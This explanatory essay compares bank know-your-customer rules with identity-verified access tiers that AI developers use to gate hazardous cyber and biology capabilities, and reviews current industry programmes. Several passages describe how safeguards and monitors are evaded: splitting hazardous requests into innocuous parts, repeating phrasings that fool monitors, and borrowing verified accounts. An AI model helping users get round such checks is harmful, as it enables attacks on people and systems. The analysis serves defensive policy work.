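# Identity-verified access tiers for dangerous AI capabilities, judged by the record of financial know-your-customer rules

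## Know-your-customer rules and access to AI models: the basics

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty of a bank or other firm to establish who a customer is before serving them. It is part of the anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which also require firms to monitor accounts, keep records and report suspicious activity. Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that administers these rules, describes three stages of laundering in its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. Criminals slip the money into the financial system (placement), move it around to hide where it came from (layering) and bring it back out looking legitimate (integration).

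Some AI developers have borrowed the idea of know-your-customer checks. They release their models' most hazardous hacking and biology capabilities only to people and organisations whose identity and professional role they have checked. A user who passes gets a higher access tier, which determines which models they can use and which requests the models will refuse. Supporters often cite banking as proof that such checks work.

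### What a bank must do

The US rules make a convenient example, because they are public and detailed and because most countries work to the same international standard.

Before opening an account, a US bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, and an individual's date of birth, under the federal regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR). For a US person, the identification number is a taxpayer number. A foreigner can instead give the number of a passport or another government document that carries a photograph or similar safeguard.

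Then the bank verifies what it has collected. It may check documents, such as a driving licence for a person or articles of incorporation for a company. It may also use methods that don't need documents, such as comparing the application with a credit agency's file or asking another bank for a reference. It needs a procedure for people who have no current photo ID or never come to a branch. It must also check whether the customer is on government lists of known or suspected terrorists.

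A bank has to meet a fairly modest standard of proof, a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, says a bank need not confirm every detail to form that belief. The bank may also finish verification after the account opens, as long as it does so within a reasonable time. Even if the name is correct, someone else may use the account. A money mule, for example, knowingly or unknowingly lets another person use their account or identity to move money, and the mule's documents can be genuine.

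Banks take an extra step when the customer is a company, because a company can hide the people behind it. A shell company, which is registered but has no real business, can be used this way. The bank therefore looks for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company or account. According to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, that means every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus an individual who controls it. If five partners owned 20 percent each, none would meet the 25 percent threshold, and the bank would have to record only whoever runs the business.

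A bank may also rely on what a company tells it about its owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners use. The manual comes from the FFIEC, a joint council of US banking regulators, and covers the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the law behind these duties. Staff who suspect that owners are trying to stay under the threshold may have to report them.

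Until February 2026, a bank had to recheck a company's beneficial owners each time the company opened another account. FinCEN then lifted that requirement by order, and on 17 November 2026 it proposed to write that change into the rule. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors warrant it. Under the proposal, banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they identify a beneficial owner. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

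After identifying a customer, the bank rates the customer's risk. The checks a bank makes on a customer are called customer due diligence, and they can be lighter (simplified) or heavier (enhanced). FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence* directs banks to consider the products the customer uses, the type of customer and the places involved, but lets each bank set its own categories. For an ordinary low-risk account, the bank may be able to understand the account's purpose from its type alone. The bank may ask a riskier customer for the source of their wealth, their occupation, financial statements, or the expected volume of transactions.

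Those answers become the baseline for monitoring. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) describes the usual routine, in which software raises an alarm and a bank officer reviews it, then either dismisses it or reports it to the authorities. Traditional systems use fixed if-then rules written by experts. A statistical system estimates a probability, F(x) = P(y = 1 | x), where x stands for the features of a transaction and y = 1 means that the bank should report it. The system raises an alarm whenever F(x) reaches a threshold ε. With a lower ε, the bank catches more launderers but also sends more innocent customers to its officers for review. To catch more launderers while flagging fewer innocent customers, the bank needs a better estimate of F.

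If the officer's suspicion holds, the bank files a suspicious activity report, which a financial firm must send to the authorities when a transaction looks criminal. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* places this duty on every US bank. The FDIC gives the banks it supervises 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if they have not yet identified a suspect. If the violation is still in progress, the bank must also report it by telephone immediately. Separately, banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000, whatever its purpose. To avoid these reports, some launderers split large sums into smaller ones, which Jensen and Iosifidis call smurfing.

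The last step is to refuse or close the account. Each bank must have procedures for when to turn an applicant away, what a customer may do during verification, and when to close an account because verification has failed. The bank keeps the customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. Banks also refuse or drop whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than they earn the bank, a practice called de-risking.

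Checking ID is therefore a fairly small part of the work. FinCEN and the banking regulators state in their guidance that an identification programme alone does not satisfy a bank's other duties.

### Where the duties come from

Legislators added these steps one at a time over about fifty years. The first, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, required banks to report large cash transactions, identify the people making them and keep records. Laundering itself became a federal crime only in 1986, and a 1992 law introduced suspicious activity reports.

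By then the effort was international. In July 1989 the leaders of seven major industrial countries and the President of the European Commission met over the drug trade and set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Its first report, FATF (1990), contained forty recommendations on national law, the role of banks and cooperation across borders. The recommendations are a standard that countries implement through their own laws. The current set, FATF (2012), last amended in June 2026, also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. A February 2025 revision requires countries to allow and encourage simplified checks where the risk is low.

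Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The act strengthened customer identification, extended anti-money-laundering programmes to all financial institutions and barred them from dealing with foreign shell banks. The US rule on beneficial owners took effect in 2016, and banks had until May 2018 to comply.

### Four things a check can do

For most of this history, Congress declared a fairly narrow purpose. The aim stated in the U.S. Code's *Records and Reports on Monetary Instruments Transactions* (2014) is to obtain records and reports that are highly useful to investigators, regulators and intelligence agencies, and it does not include preventing laundering. Congress rewrote the clause in January 2021. The purposes in the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title now include preventing laundering, tracking criminal money, and sharing information to "identify,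 stop, and apprehend" launderers. An accompanying note on ownership reporting adds the aim of discouraging the use of shell corporations.

These are different jobs, and a check can be good at one and bad at another.

The most obvious purpose of an identity check is to keep people out. For example, a bank clerk who spots a forged passport refuses to open the account. How well this works depends on how well the check resists people who are trying to beat it. A gang doesn't need a forged passport if it has a mule, someone willing to open the account in their own name.

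Checks may also deter people who could have passed them but don't want their names on file. This can work even when a check lets some bad actors through, because deterrence depends on the applicant's fear of being caught. The effect is very hard to measure, since people who stay away leave no record, and some of them will have gone to a bank with laxer checks.

Detection happens later, while the account is in use. Suppose a café's account starts receiving large transfers from six countries. The payments stand out because the bank knows that the customer is a café. Payments that don't fit the customer can also expose a mule's account, so detection may succeed even after the check at account opening has failed.

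Finally, identity checks can help investigators find the culprit after the harm has happened, which is the job closest to the original purpose of the Bank Secrecy Act. Investigators want a name and an address. If the name belongs to a mule, they at least have someone to question, but they have much less if it belongs to nobody.

No single statistic covers all four. The interdiction rate, for instance, is the share of criminal money that authorities seize or confiscate, and it mainly reflects detection and the investigations that follow. The rate can be low even when deterrence is strong, because it leaves out crimes that people decided not to commit.

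### How people reach an AI model

Whether an AI developer can do any of these jobs depends first on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls. Users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can log use and withdraw access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, and run it outside the developer's control. The developer cannot see the requests or take the copies back.

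Egan and Heim (2023) draw the same contrast for hardware in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A cloud company can shut off a customer's access to its chips at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after export. Their scheme checks developers who rent computing power to train models, not people who use finished ones, but the same logic applies to both. Access tiers need hosted models, because a developer who asks for ID before a download still loses control of the model once the download finishes.

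Developers of hosted models limit what users can get in two main ways. They train the model to decline certain requests (a response called a refusal). Users sometimes find wordings that get round this training, so many developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate program that reads the request, the answer or both and estimates the likelihood that they contain forbidden material. If the estimate is above some threshold, the system blocks the answer or flags the exchange for review. As when a bank sets ε, a lower threshold stops more misuse but also more legitimate work. A higher access tier relaxes the refusals, the classifier or both for users the developer has admitted.

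The hard cases are dual-use requests, which may serve a harmless or harmful purpose depending on who makes them and why. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, gives the example of a genuine cybersecurity firm that uses AI to find weaknesses in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them. An unknown entity in North Korea could send an identical request. A classifier that reads only the words cannot tell the two apart, however accurate it is. A check on the customer is one way to get the missing information about the sender.

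The steps BlueDot proposes for AI companies closely follow those for banks. The company would ask customers for an ID or a photograph, their intended use, and evidence that they handle risky capabilities responsibly. It would then build a risk profile, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and report suspicious activity to law enforcement.

### Identity, role and permission

Identity verification, role verification and authorisation of a particular use are separate checks, though they are easily confused. Identity verification establishes that an applicant is the real person or organisation they claim to be. Role verification establishes that the applicant does the work, or holds the credential, that justifies access. Authorisation is permission to do a specific task on a specific target at a specific time.

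Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the holes. Suppose a tester's passport is genuine, her face matches the photograph, and her employer confirms her job. She could still ask the model to help her get into the network of a hospital that has never hired her firm. She has no permission to test that network, so the attempt is a crime in most countries.

Nothing in the tester's file would show that she lacked permission to test a network. Permission usually comes from a contract between her firm and the network's owner, which lists the systems she may test and when. To check, an AI provider would have to see the contract for every job or get confirmation from the owner; otherwise it would have to take her word.

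Banks only partly solve the same problem. They check documents to verify identity, and they ask about occupation and source of wealth, which comes close to establishing the customer's role. To judge individual payments, they mostly rely on monitoring, which compares what the customer does with what the bank expected. That works when misuse looks out of character, as it did with the café. It works less well for a malicious request to break into a hospital's network, because the request looks like a penetration tester's ordinary work.

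## The argument for limiting dangerous capabilities to verified users

The idea of screening people before they can use dangerous AI capabilities dates back to at least 2023, when *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggested that AI companies offer such capabilities only through cloud services and screen customers first. That year, Egan and Heim conceded that their know-your-customer scheme for cloud companies would miss smaller models that already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. Checking a model's users can cover small models too, as long as the developer hosts them.

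The argument concerns people who misuse AI, not models that cause harm on their own. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse, in which a user wants something harmful, from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Checking a virologist's passport does nothing about a misaligned model, because the danger comes from the model.

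### Six premises

Broken into steps, the argument has six premises, and different evidence would support or undermine each.

1. The content of a dual-use request often cannot show whether it is harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, perhaps to fix them and perhaps to exploit them. Experts could test the premise by judging real requests without knowing who sent them. If they could reliably pick out the malicious ones, developers would need better classifiers rather than ID checks.

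2. Verified identity and role say something about intent. For this to be true, people who hold the credential must be less likely to misuse the model than people who lack it. A developer could compare rates of confirmed misuse in the two groups. Similar rates would refute the premise.

3. Credentials are hard to forge or borrow. A developer could hire testers to get in with false or rented identities, and record how often they succeed and what they spend. A cheap trade in verified accounts would count heavily against the premise.

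4. Users who have given their names are less likely to misuse a model, or easier to stop if they do. If attempts fell after checks began, and did not reappear at other companies, that would suggest deterrence. Bans or arrests that cut an attack short would show that names help to stop one. Banned users who soon came back under other names would point the other way.

5. Misusers have no equally capable alternative without a gate. Researchers can test this by giving the same hazardous tasks to gated models, open-weight models and less restrictive rivals. The answer can change with every new release.

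6. The burden on legitimate users is tolerable. It would help to know how many people apply, how long they wait, and how many fail or give up. The premise would be in trouble if qualified people stayed out in large numbers, especially if most of them worked in small firms or poorer countries.

How much each premise matters depends on what the identity check is for. A developer that wants to separate trustworthy users from dangerous ones needs a credential that reveals something about intent, while a developer that only wants to be able to catch people who misuse the capability needs only a name that leads to the right person.

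Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* focuses mostly on catching people who misuse AI. It proposes that a developer train its main model without biology data and sell biology answers through a separate service that requires identification such as a passport. This requirement makes it hard to open a second account and lets the authorities find the user.

Identity verification can work even with poor monitoring. Suppose that a bioweapon project needs 100 queries, and that the monitors have only a 5 percent chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is then 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. One detection is enough, because the developer then bans the user and calls the FBI. Without a passport check, a user banned at query 60 could open a new account and continue with query 61.

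This calculation favors the plan by treating the 100 queries as independent draws. Someone who finds a phrasing that fools the monitors once can probably use it again, and Redwood Research accepts that the plan fails against a person who can fool them consistently. Even one-time successes add up, since if 200 people tried, about one would get through on average. Redwood proposes closing the service or making it much more reliable once more than three FBI investigations are open.

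Redwood Research estimated that a developer might let through as many as 100,000 malicious hacking queries and still keep damage below $100 million, whereas a few hundred malicious queries could be too many in biology. But that estimate assumed that models would mainly save human hackers some labour. OpenAI now describes models that work on their own for hours or even days, and a single request to one of them can replace a great many requests to older models.

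### Matching credentials to questions

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting users question by question. It opens with the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Either a vaccine developer or someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system might ask this.

Under the proposal, experts divide the sensitive knowledge in their field into categories and decide which credential each one requires. In the paper's pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is open to anyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. As the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category. If the user lacks the credential, the system refuses by default and explains which check the user would need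 to pass to get the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange and hold the answer for review.

This makes classification easier, because the classifier has to detect from the text that an answer is about virology and no longer has to infer why someone asked.

Wybitul claims that such checks can leave users no worse off. If a developer asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, a legitimate user can either verify and get an answer or ignore the offer and get the same refusal. That is right as long as the list of refused requests stays the same, but it might grow. Once professionals have a way past a refusal, the developer has less to lose by refusing everyone else. OpenAI announced its verified access alongside automated monitors for suspicious cyber activity, and warned that these might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted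 them. A programmer whose harmless work triggers a monitor then has to verify or put up with the interruption.

Letting verified users make requests that a model now refuses makes the model more useful, but it doesn't make anyone safer than before. To improve safety, the developer has to require verification for some questions that the model now answers for everyone, so legitimate users lose the ability to ask them without a check. Wybitul acknowledges this drawback and treats the two cases separately.

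Wybitul argues that the burden of verification can be small. Even a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85 percent of queries. The estimate comes from a million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, already grouped by topic. Wybitul counted topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "immune" or "genom", and excluded some obvious false matches such as "agric". A similar search for any kind of biology gave 2.98 percent. For comparison, one existing set of safety classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5 percent of queries, according to the paper.

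However, the 0.85 percent is a share of conversations, not of the people who would face the checks. If every user had 100 conversations and the pathogen questions fell among them at random, 57 percent of users would run into a check at least once. If all the questions came from a small group of biologists, only about 1 percent of users would run into one, but they would face a check on nearly everything they asked. The data also leave out businesses that connect to the model through their own software, which might include many laboratories. The figure makes it plausible that most people would rarely notice the checks, but it is little evidence of how much they would disrupt a virologist's work.

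The DeepMind paper describes a broader version of the same idea. A developer would first decide which uses deserve access, and might ask applicants for a statement of intended use, much as universities review risky research protocols. It would then vet the user with methods borrowed from banks, checking government ID, lists of known terrorists, news coverage, and the applicant's past queries. After granting access, it would keep checking that the user's queries matched the stated purpose.

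*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes two ways to restrict access. In the first, everyone uses the same model, and the system checks a user's permission only when a request involves a dangerous capability. In the second, the public gets a model without the capability, and approved users get a separate, secured service. The first design fails whenever the system doesn't recognize that a request is dangerous. The second avoids that problem if the developer can remove the capability, but Redwood Research doubted that anyone could do this for hacking, since the main model would probably be capable of cybercrime anyway.

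*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and AI, argues in one paragraph for limiting dangerous capabilities to verified users. Under its proposal, virologists who study pathogens could use dual-use capabilities after proper verification. The developer could keep safeguards on new anonymous accounts and lift them for business customers. Bad actors would find it harder to get access, and anyone the developer banned would have to get past the identity check again to return.

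But a business customer may have thousands of employees, and the developer learns almost nothing about any one of them from a contract with their employer. Elsewhere, *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that people with access to bioweapon protocols go through rigorous vetting and continuous monitoring. That is a security clearance, which is far more demanding than a bank's checks on its customers.

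### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

Wybitul's system needs a classifier that can identify what an answer is about, which isn't always possible for new biological designs. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, point out that no current tool can reliably predict whether a newly designed protein will be dangerous, and that searches for similarity to known pathogens miss novel designs. They would therefore also assess the user, and leave much of that assessment to universities, companies and other research institutions.

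A researcher applies through their institution, which confirms their identity, role and purpose. The company that hosts the model keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do these checks, and sets stricter conditions for more dangerous tools. It refuses access to people and organisations on government sanctions lists. A small firm without its own biosafety committee can find a larger sponsor, or perhaps pay a third party to vet it.

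The host then screens what the model produces. Suppose a researcher who has declared work on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags them, and a reviewer finds that they fit the declared purpose. If someone who claims to study mitochondrial genomes produces the same sequences, the reviewer investigates further. The host also looks for patterns over months. A human has to approve any suspension. Hosts could share a list of banned users and institutions, so that a banned user couldn't simply move to the next company.

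Feldman and colleagues took this structure from anti-money-laundering rules, which they call "a proven model from financial compliance", but they offer little proof. They observe that payment systems still handle enormous volumes under these rules, which suggests that customers can tolerate the checks. They cite FATF guidance for the claim that monitoring and reporting help to disrupt illicit finance, but that guidance describes how banks should apply the rules and doesn't show how much laundering they prevent.

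A bank holds both the customer's file and the customer's transactions, but this scheme splits the equivalent information between the university and the host. The university knows the researcher but sees little of what they do with the model, while the host sees the use but knows little about the researcher. Feldman and colleagues consider this an advantage, since each side can catch what the other misses. It works only if the two share information, and a university has a reason not to report its doubts about a researcher if it expects that doing so would lose access for all its staff.

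The essay *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours controlling physical steps such as DNA synthesis rather than access to models, because this depends much less on whether models are open or closed. Feldman and colleagues support those controls too, but argue that they are not enough because people can still accumulate dangerous knowledge, pass designs around or order the DNA abroad. Checking DNA orders also does nothing to prevent hacking.

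### Tiers set by public bodies

In all these plans, the company that runs the model decides who gets access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give much of that power to public bodies and divide AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning have limited capabilities, and anyone may use them anonymously. Researchers and businesses may use systems for exploration, subject to registration, identity checks and usage records that become stricter as capability rises. Frontier systems are for vetted organisations with approved purposes, and the operator logs all use and can withdraw access.

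Four criteria determine a system's tier: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). Each criterion points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one wins:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A developer can't lower a system's tier by giving it a harmless label. A homework tutor that can also run for long periods with control over outside accounts moves towards the top tier because of its autonomy.

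Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers and that an international standards body publish common criteria. They consider self-assessment by developers fast but unverified, and legal thresholds slow and coarse. They accept that their plan concentrates the strongest capabilities among fewer users, that some developers will publish their models anyway, and that regulators would have to coordinate across borders.

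The main difficulty with Toh and Jain's plan is that it classifies whole systems. Wybitul would let an unverified person ask a frontier model for a soup recipe and would block only the question about viral proteins. Taken literally, Toh and Jain's top tier would block the recipe too, because only vetted organisations would have access to the model. That makes the burden on legitimate users much harder to defend. The plan also leaves open how to vet those organisations.

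Public control has its own risks. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory review of frontier models before release, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting them first. Sexton also describes how the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. A public body that assigned tiers this way would be no more predictable than a company.

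### When harmless requests add up

The premise that content often can't reveal harm is well supported, at least for single requests. An attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look ordinary, then combine the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with fifty hazardous biology questions that safety-trained models tended to refuse and weak models could not answer. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly. Splitting the questions up and using a weak model to combine the replies produced correct answers to about half. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

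The person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT questions beforehand. According to Brown and colleagues, the person asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but did not directly ask how to build a bomb.

This case gives only limited support to the argument for access tiers. It confirms that a single question can look innocent, but no developer would demand a credential from everyone who asks about fireworks, so the question would have been allowed under any of the proposals above. A tier restricts only what the developer puts in it. Wybitul proposes putting the ambiguous pieces in as well, and that broader version is the one that burdens legitimate users.

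When a user splits a task into parts, each part looks harmless, but together they may form a recognisable plan. Content can therefore reveal more than the premise suggests. Brown and colleagues found some promise in defences that track a user's requests over time, and *Magnet* (2026) likewise looks for capabilities that a user builds up over separate sessions. Both approaches require the developer to know which requests belong together.

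Identity checks can help a service detect attacks split into many requests. If each person can have only one account, their requests stay in one history. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when attackers can spread requests over accounts that the service cannot link, and can keep retrying, even an ideal monitor cannot stop them without also blocking many innocent users. The paper's suggested remedies include reliable links between accounts and a cost for each new identity.

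Banks know this problem from customers who split cash deposits to stay under $10,000. Lawmakers eventually made the splitting itself a crime, as the DeepMind paper notes. An AI developer can ban a user for splitting requests, but it cannot make this a crime or see the user's requests to other companies. Three verified colleagues could also each ask for a third of the answer and combine the parts.

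### What a credential says about intent

A credential cannot prove that someone means well, but it can shift the odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an admitted user is a misuser equal the odds among applicants multiplied by

P(pass | misuser) / P(pass | legitimate user)

The smaller this ratio, the more informative the check is. For a passport, the ratio is probably close to one, since most people with bad intentions have a genuine passport, as most other people do. A passport check works by deterring some people and making the rest traceable. A biosafety certificate should have a lower ratio, because few would-be attackers hold one. But many legitimate users don't hold one either, and each one who fails the check raises the ratio.

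Suppose, as an invented example, that one applicant in 10,000 plans to misuse the model, and that the check admits 5 percent of these people and 80 percent of legitimate applicants. The ratio of the two admission rates is 0.0625, so about one admitted user in 160,000 is a misuser. That may be good enough where harm builds up slowly, but in biology one person could be too many. Neither Wybitul nor Feldman and colleagues measure how often verified people misuse models, so the real ratio could be much better or worse.

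Requiring a professional credential also keeps out most misusers without top expertise, who have the most to gain from a model's help. Redwood Research worried mainly about small groups of such people, who could get advice from a model that human experts would refuse to give them. A trained virologist needs less help, so the remaining risk is smaller than the number of dangerous insiders would suggest. But even experts may now learn a lot from a model. Wybitul cites a 2025 study in which frontier models had more tacit knowledge than 94 percent of expert virologists.

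*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends tying access to verified purposes as well as verified users. This helps against a person whose requests don't fit their stated purpose, but much less against an insider whose real job covers the dangerous material. Feldman and colleagues concede that someone with a genuine affiliation could do legitimate work while slowly gathering knowledge for a harmful end, and that no access system fully solves this. A vaccine researcher with a harmful plan could generate the same viral sequences as in their influenza example, under the same declared purpose, and the reviewer would have the same reason to approve them.

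## How current programmes check identity and role

The cyber programmes that put this argument into practice are less than a year old. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, together with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who verified their identity faced fewer blocks on security work. Teams that wanted a more permissive model had to ask to join an invitation-only programme.

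In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI wanted objective admission criteria, such as "strong KYC and identity verification". But Willison (2026) noted that a photo of a government ID was enough only for basic access, and that the best tools required a separate application. By May, Vaughan's *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (2026) listed three levels above ordinary use, for verified individuals, organisations and invited researchers.

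According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company started in April by giving its most capable model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. A separate Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on less capable Claude models for vetted security teams.

Both companies then reorganised their programmes. OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and split it into Blue and Red tiers on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers and made Mythos, the model line it had reserved for Glasswing, available in all of them (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The rules still change almost every month, and in early December 2026 they stood as follows.

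### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Claude models on general release block most cyber work, so security professionals have good reason to apply for verified access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers. Defense Access is for people who protect systems, for example by analysing malware or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, and it also covers writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access covers permitted attacks on critical systems such as power grids, interbank transfers and flight operating systems. Even in this tier, Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

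To verify their identity on Claude, applicants show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check and holds the images. Persona accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, phone-based IDs or employee badges. The check usually takes under five minutes, and applicants can try again if a photo is blurred.

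An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. The list doesn't include its owners, although a US bank would have to identify them before opening an account.

The evidence of role that Anthropic asks for depends on the tier. For Defense Access, applicants only have to describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one credential in its own name. This could be an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company with its own red team has to document its security programme, for example with a current audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader and show certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers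 evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. A European grid operator's testers would presumably go through the same review.

Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, all from the team named in the application. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation. The published requirements list identity details for the applicant but no document check for colleagues. At the Red Team level, the applicant may therefore be the only person who shows a passport, with the employer vouching for up to 74 others.

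Organisations must also formally declare that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these include phishing-resistant logins, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Anthropic's software enforces some related settings, such as restrictions on API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model), but the company relies on the applicant's word for background checks. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys.

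Participants must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can do internal work without retention. The company aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but high demand has made Red Team reviews slower. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

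According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), at launch the Blue tier removed the filters that screen requests to the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier added access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to decline requests less often.

OpenAI compared the tiers using requests for advanced attacks, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary access and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0 percent. The test gives little evidence of how much Blue helps with routine defence, because it consists of requests that Blue isn't meant to cover. But for the most dangerous work, nearly all the extra capability requires Red access, so the checks at that tier matter far more than those for Blue.

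Since then, OpenAI has released newer models, and Blue reduces refusals on only some of them. Blue users now get fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models refuse less only under Red. All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval to use the stronger specialist model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced on 5 November.

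An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona runs OpenAI's check too, combining a government ID with know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

Unlike the ID, the key makes it much harder for a thief to take over a verified account, because it stores a login secret that nobody can copy to another device. But it doesn't show the owner's profession, and the owner could still lend it to someone. OpenAI first set the deadline for these keys at 1 September and later extended it to 1 October for existing users. According to OpenAI, a user who loses approval for not having a key has to verify their identity again.

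Individuals can't apply for Red, though OpenAI acknowledges that some have access as an exception. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security capabilities, their planned work and the accounts they will use. It promises "stronger verification" for Red but publishes nothing like Anthropic's list of certificates and accreditations. Red's role check may well be demanding, but outsiders can't judge it.

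Neither Blue nor Red allows a customer to resell access, pass it on, or build it into a product for outside users. Without this ban, one verified firm could give access to any number of people whom OpenAI had never checked. Anthropic has its own version of the rule, reasoning that the risk is greatest when someone can steer the model directly and much lower when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch.

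Both companies therefore offer a way for firms that serve clients to get access. Under OpenAI's partner programme, trained staff at the partner firm operate the model and the client receives the result. Anthropic approves similar managed services case by case. It also accepts defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

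### Google's Fairwind Program

Google has moved more slowly towards open applications. In July it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria. On 2 September, Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) announced the Fairwind Program, which gives priority to governments, critical infrastructure operators and major technology platforms.

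Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct, but Google doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy them. Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing teams. They must track what those employees do, and they can't share or sell access. Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, so the process starts from an existing business relationship.

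### Biology access through institutions

In biology, OpenAI admits organisations rather than individuals, much as Feldman and colleagues recommend. An early version, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, was for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI now has one access route for its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, its family of life-science models.

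For the general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply for the organisation. The research must also fit the institution's mission. This simple check could catch an obvious mismatch, such as a dairy company that wants to redesign a virus.

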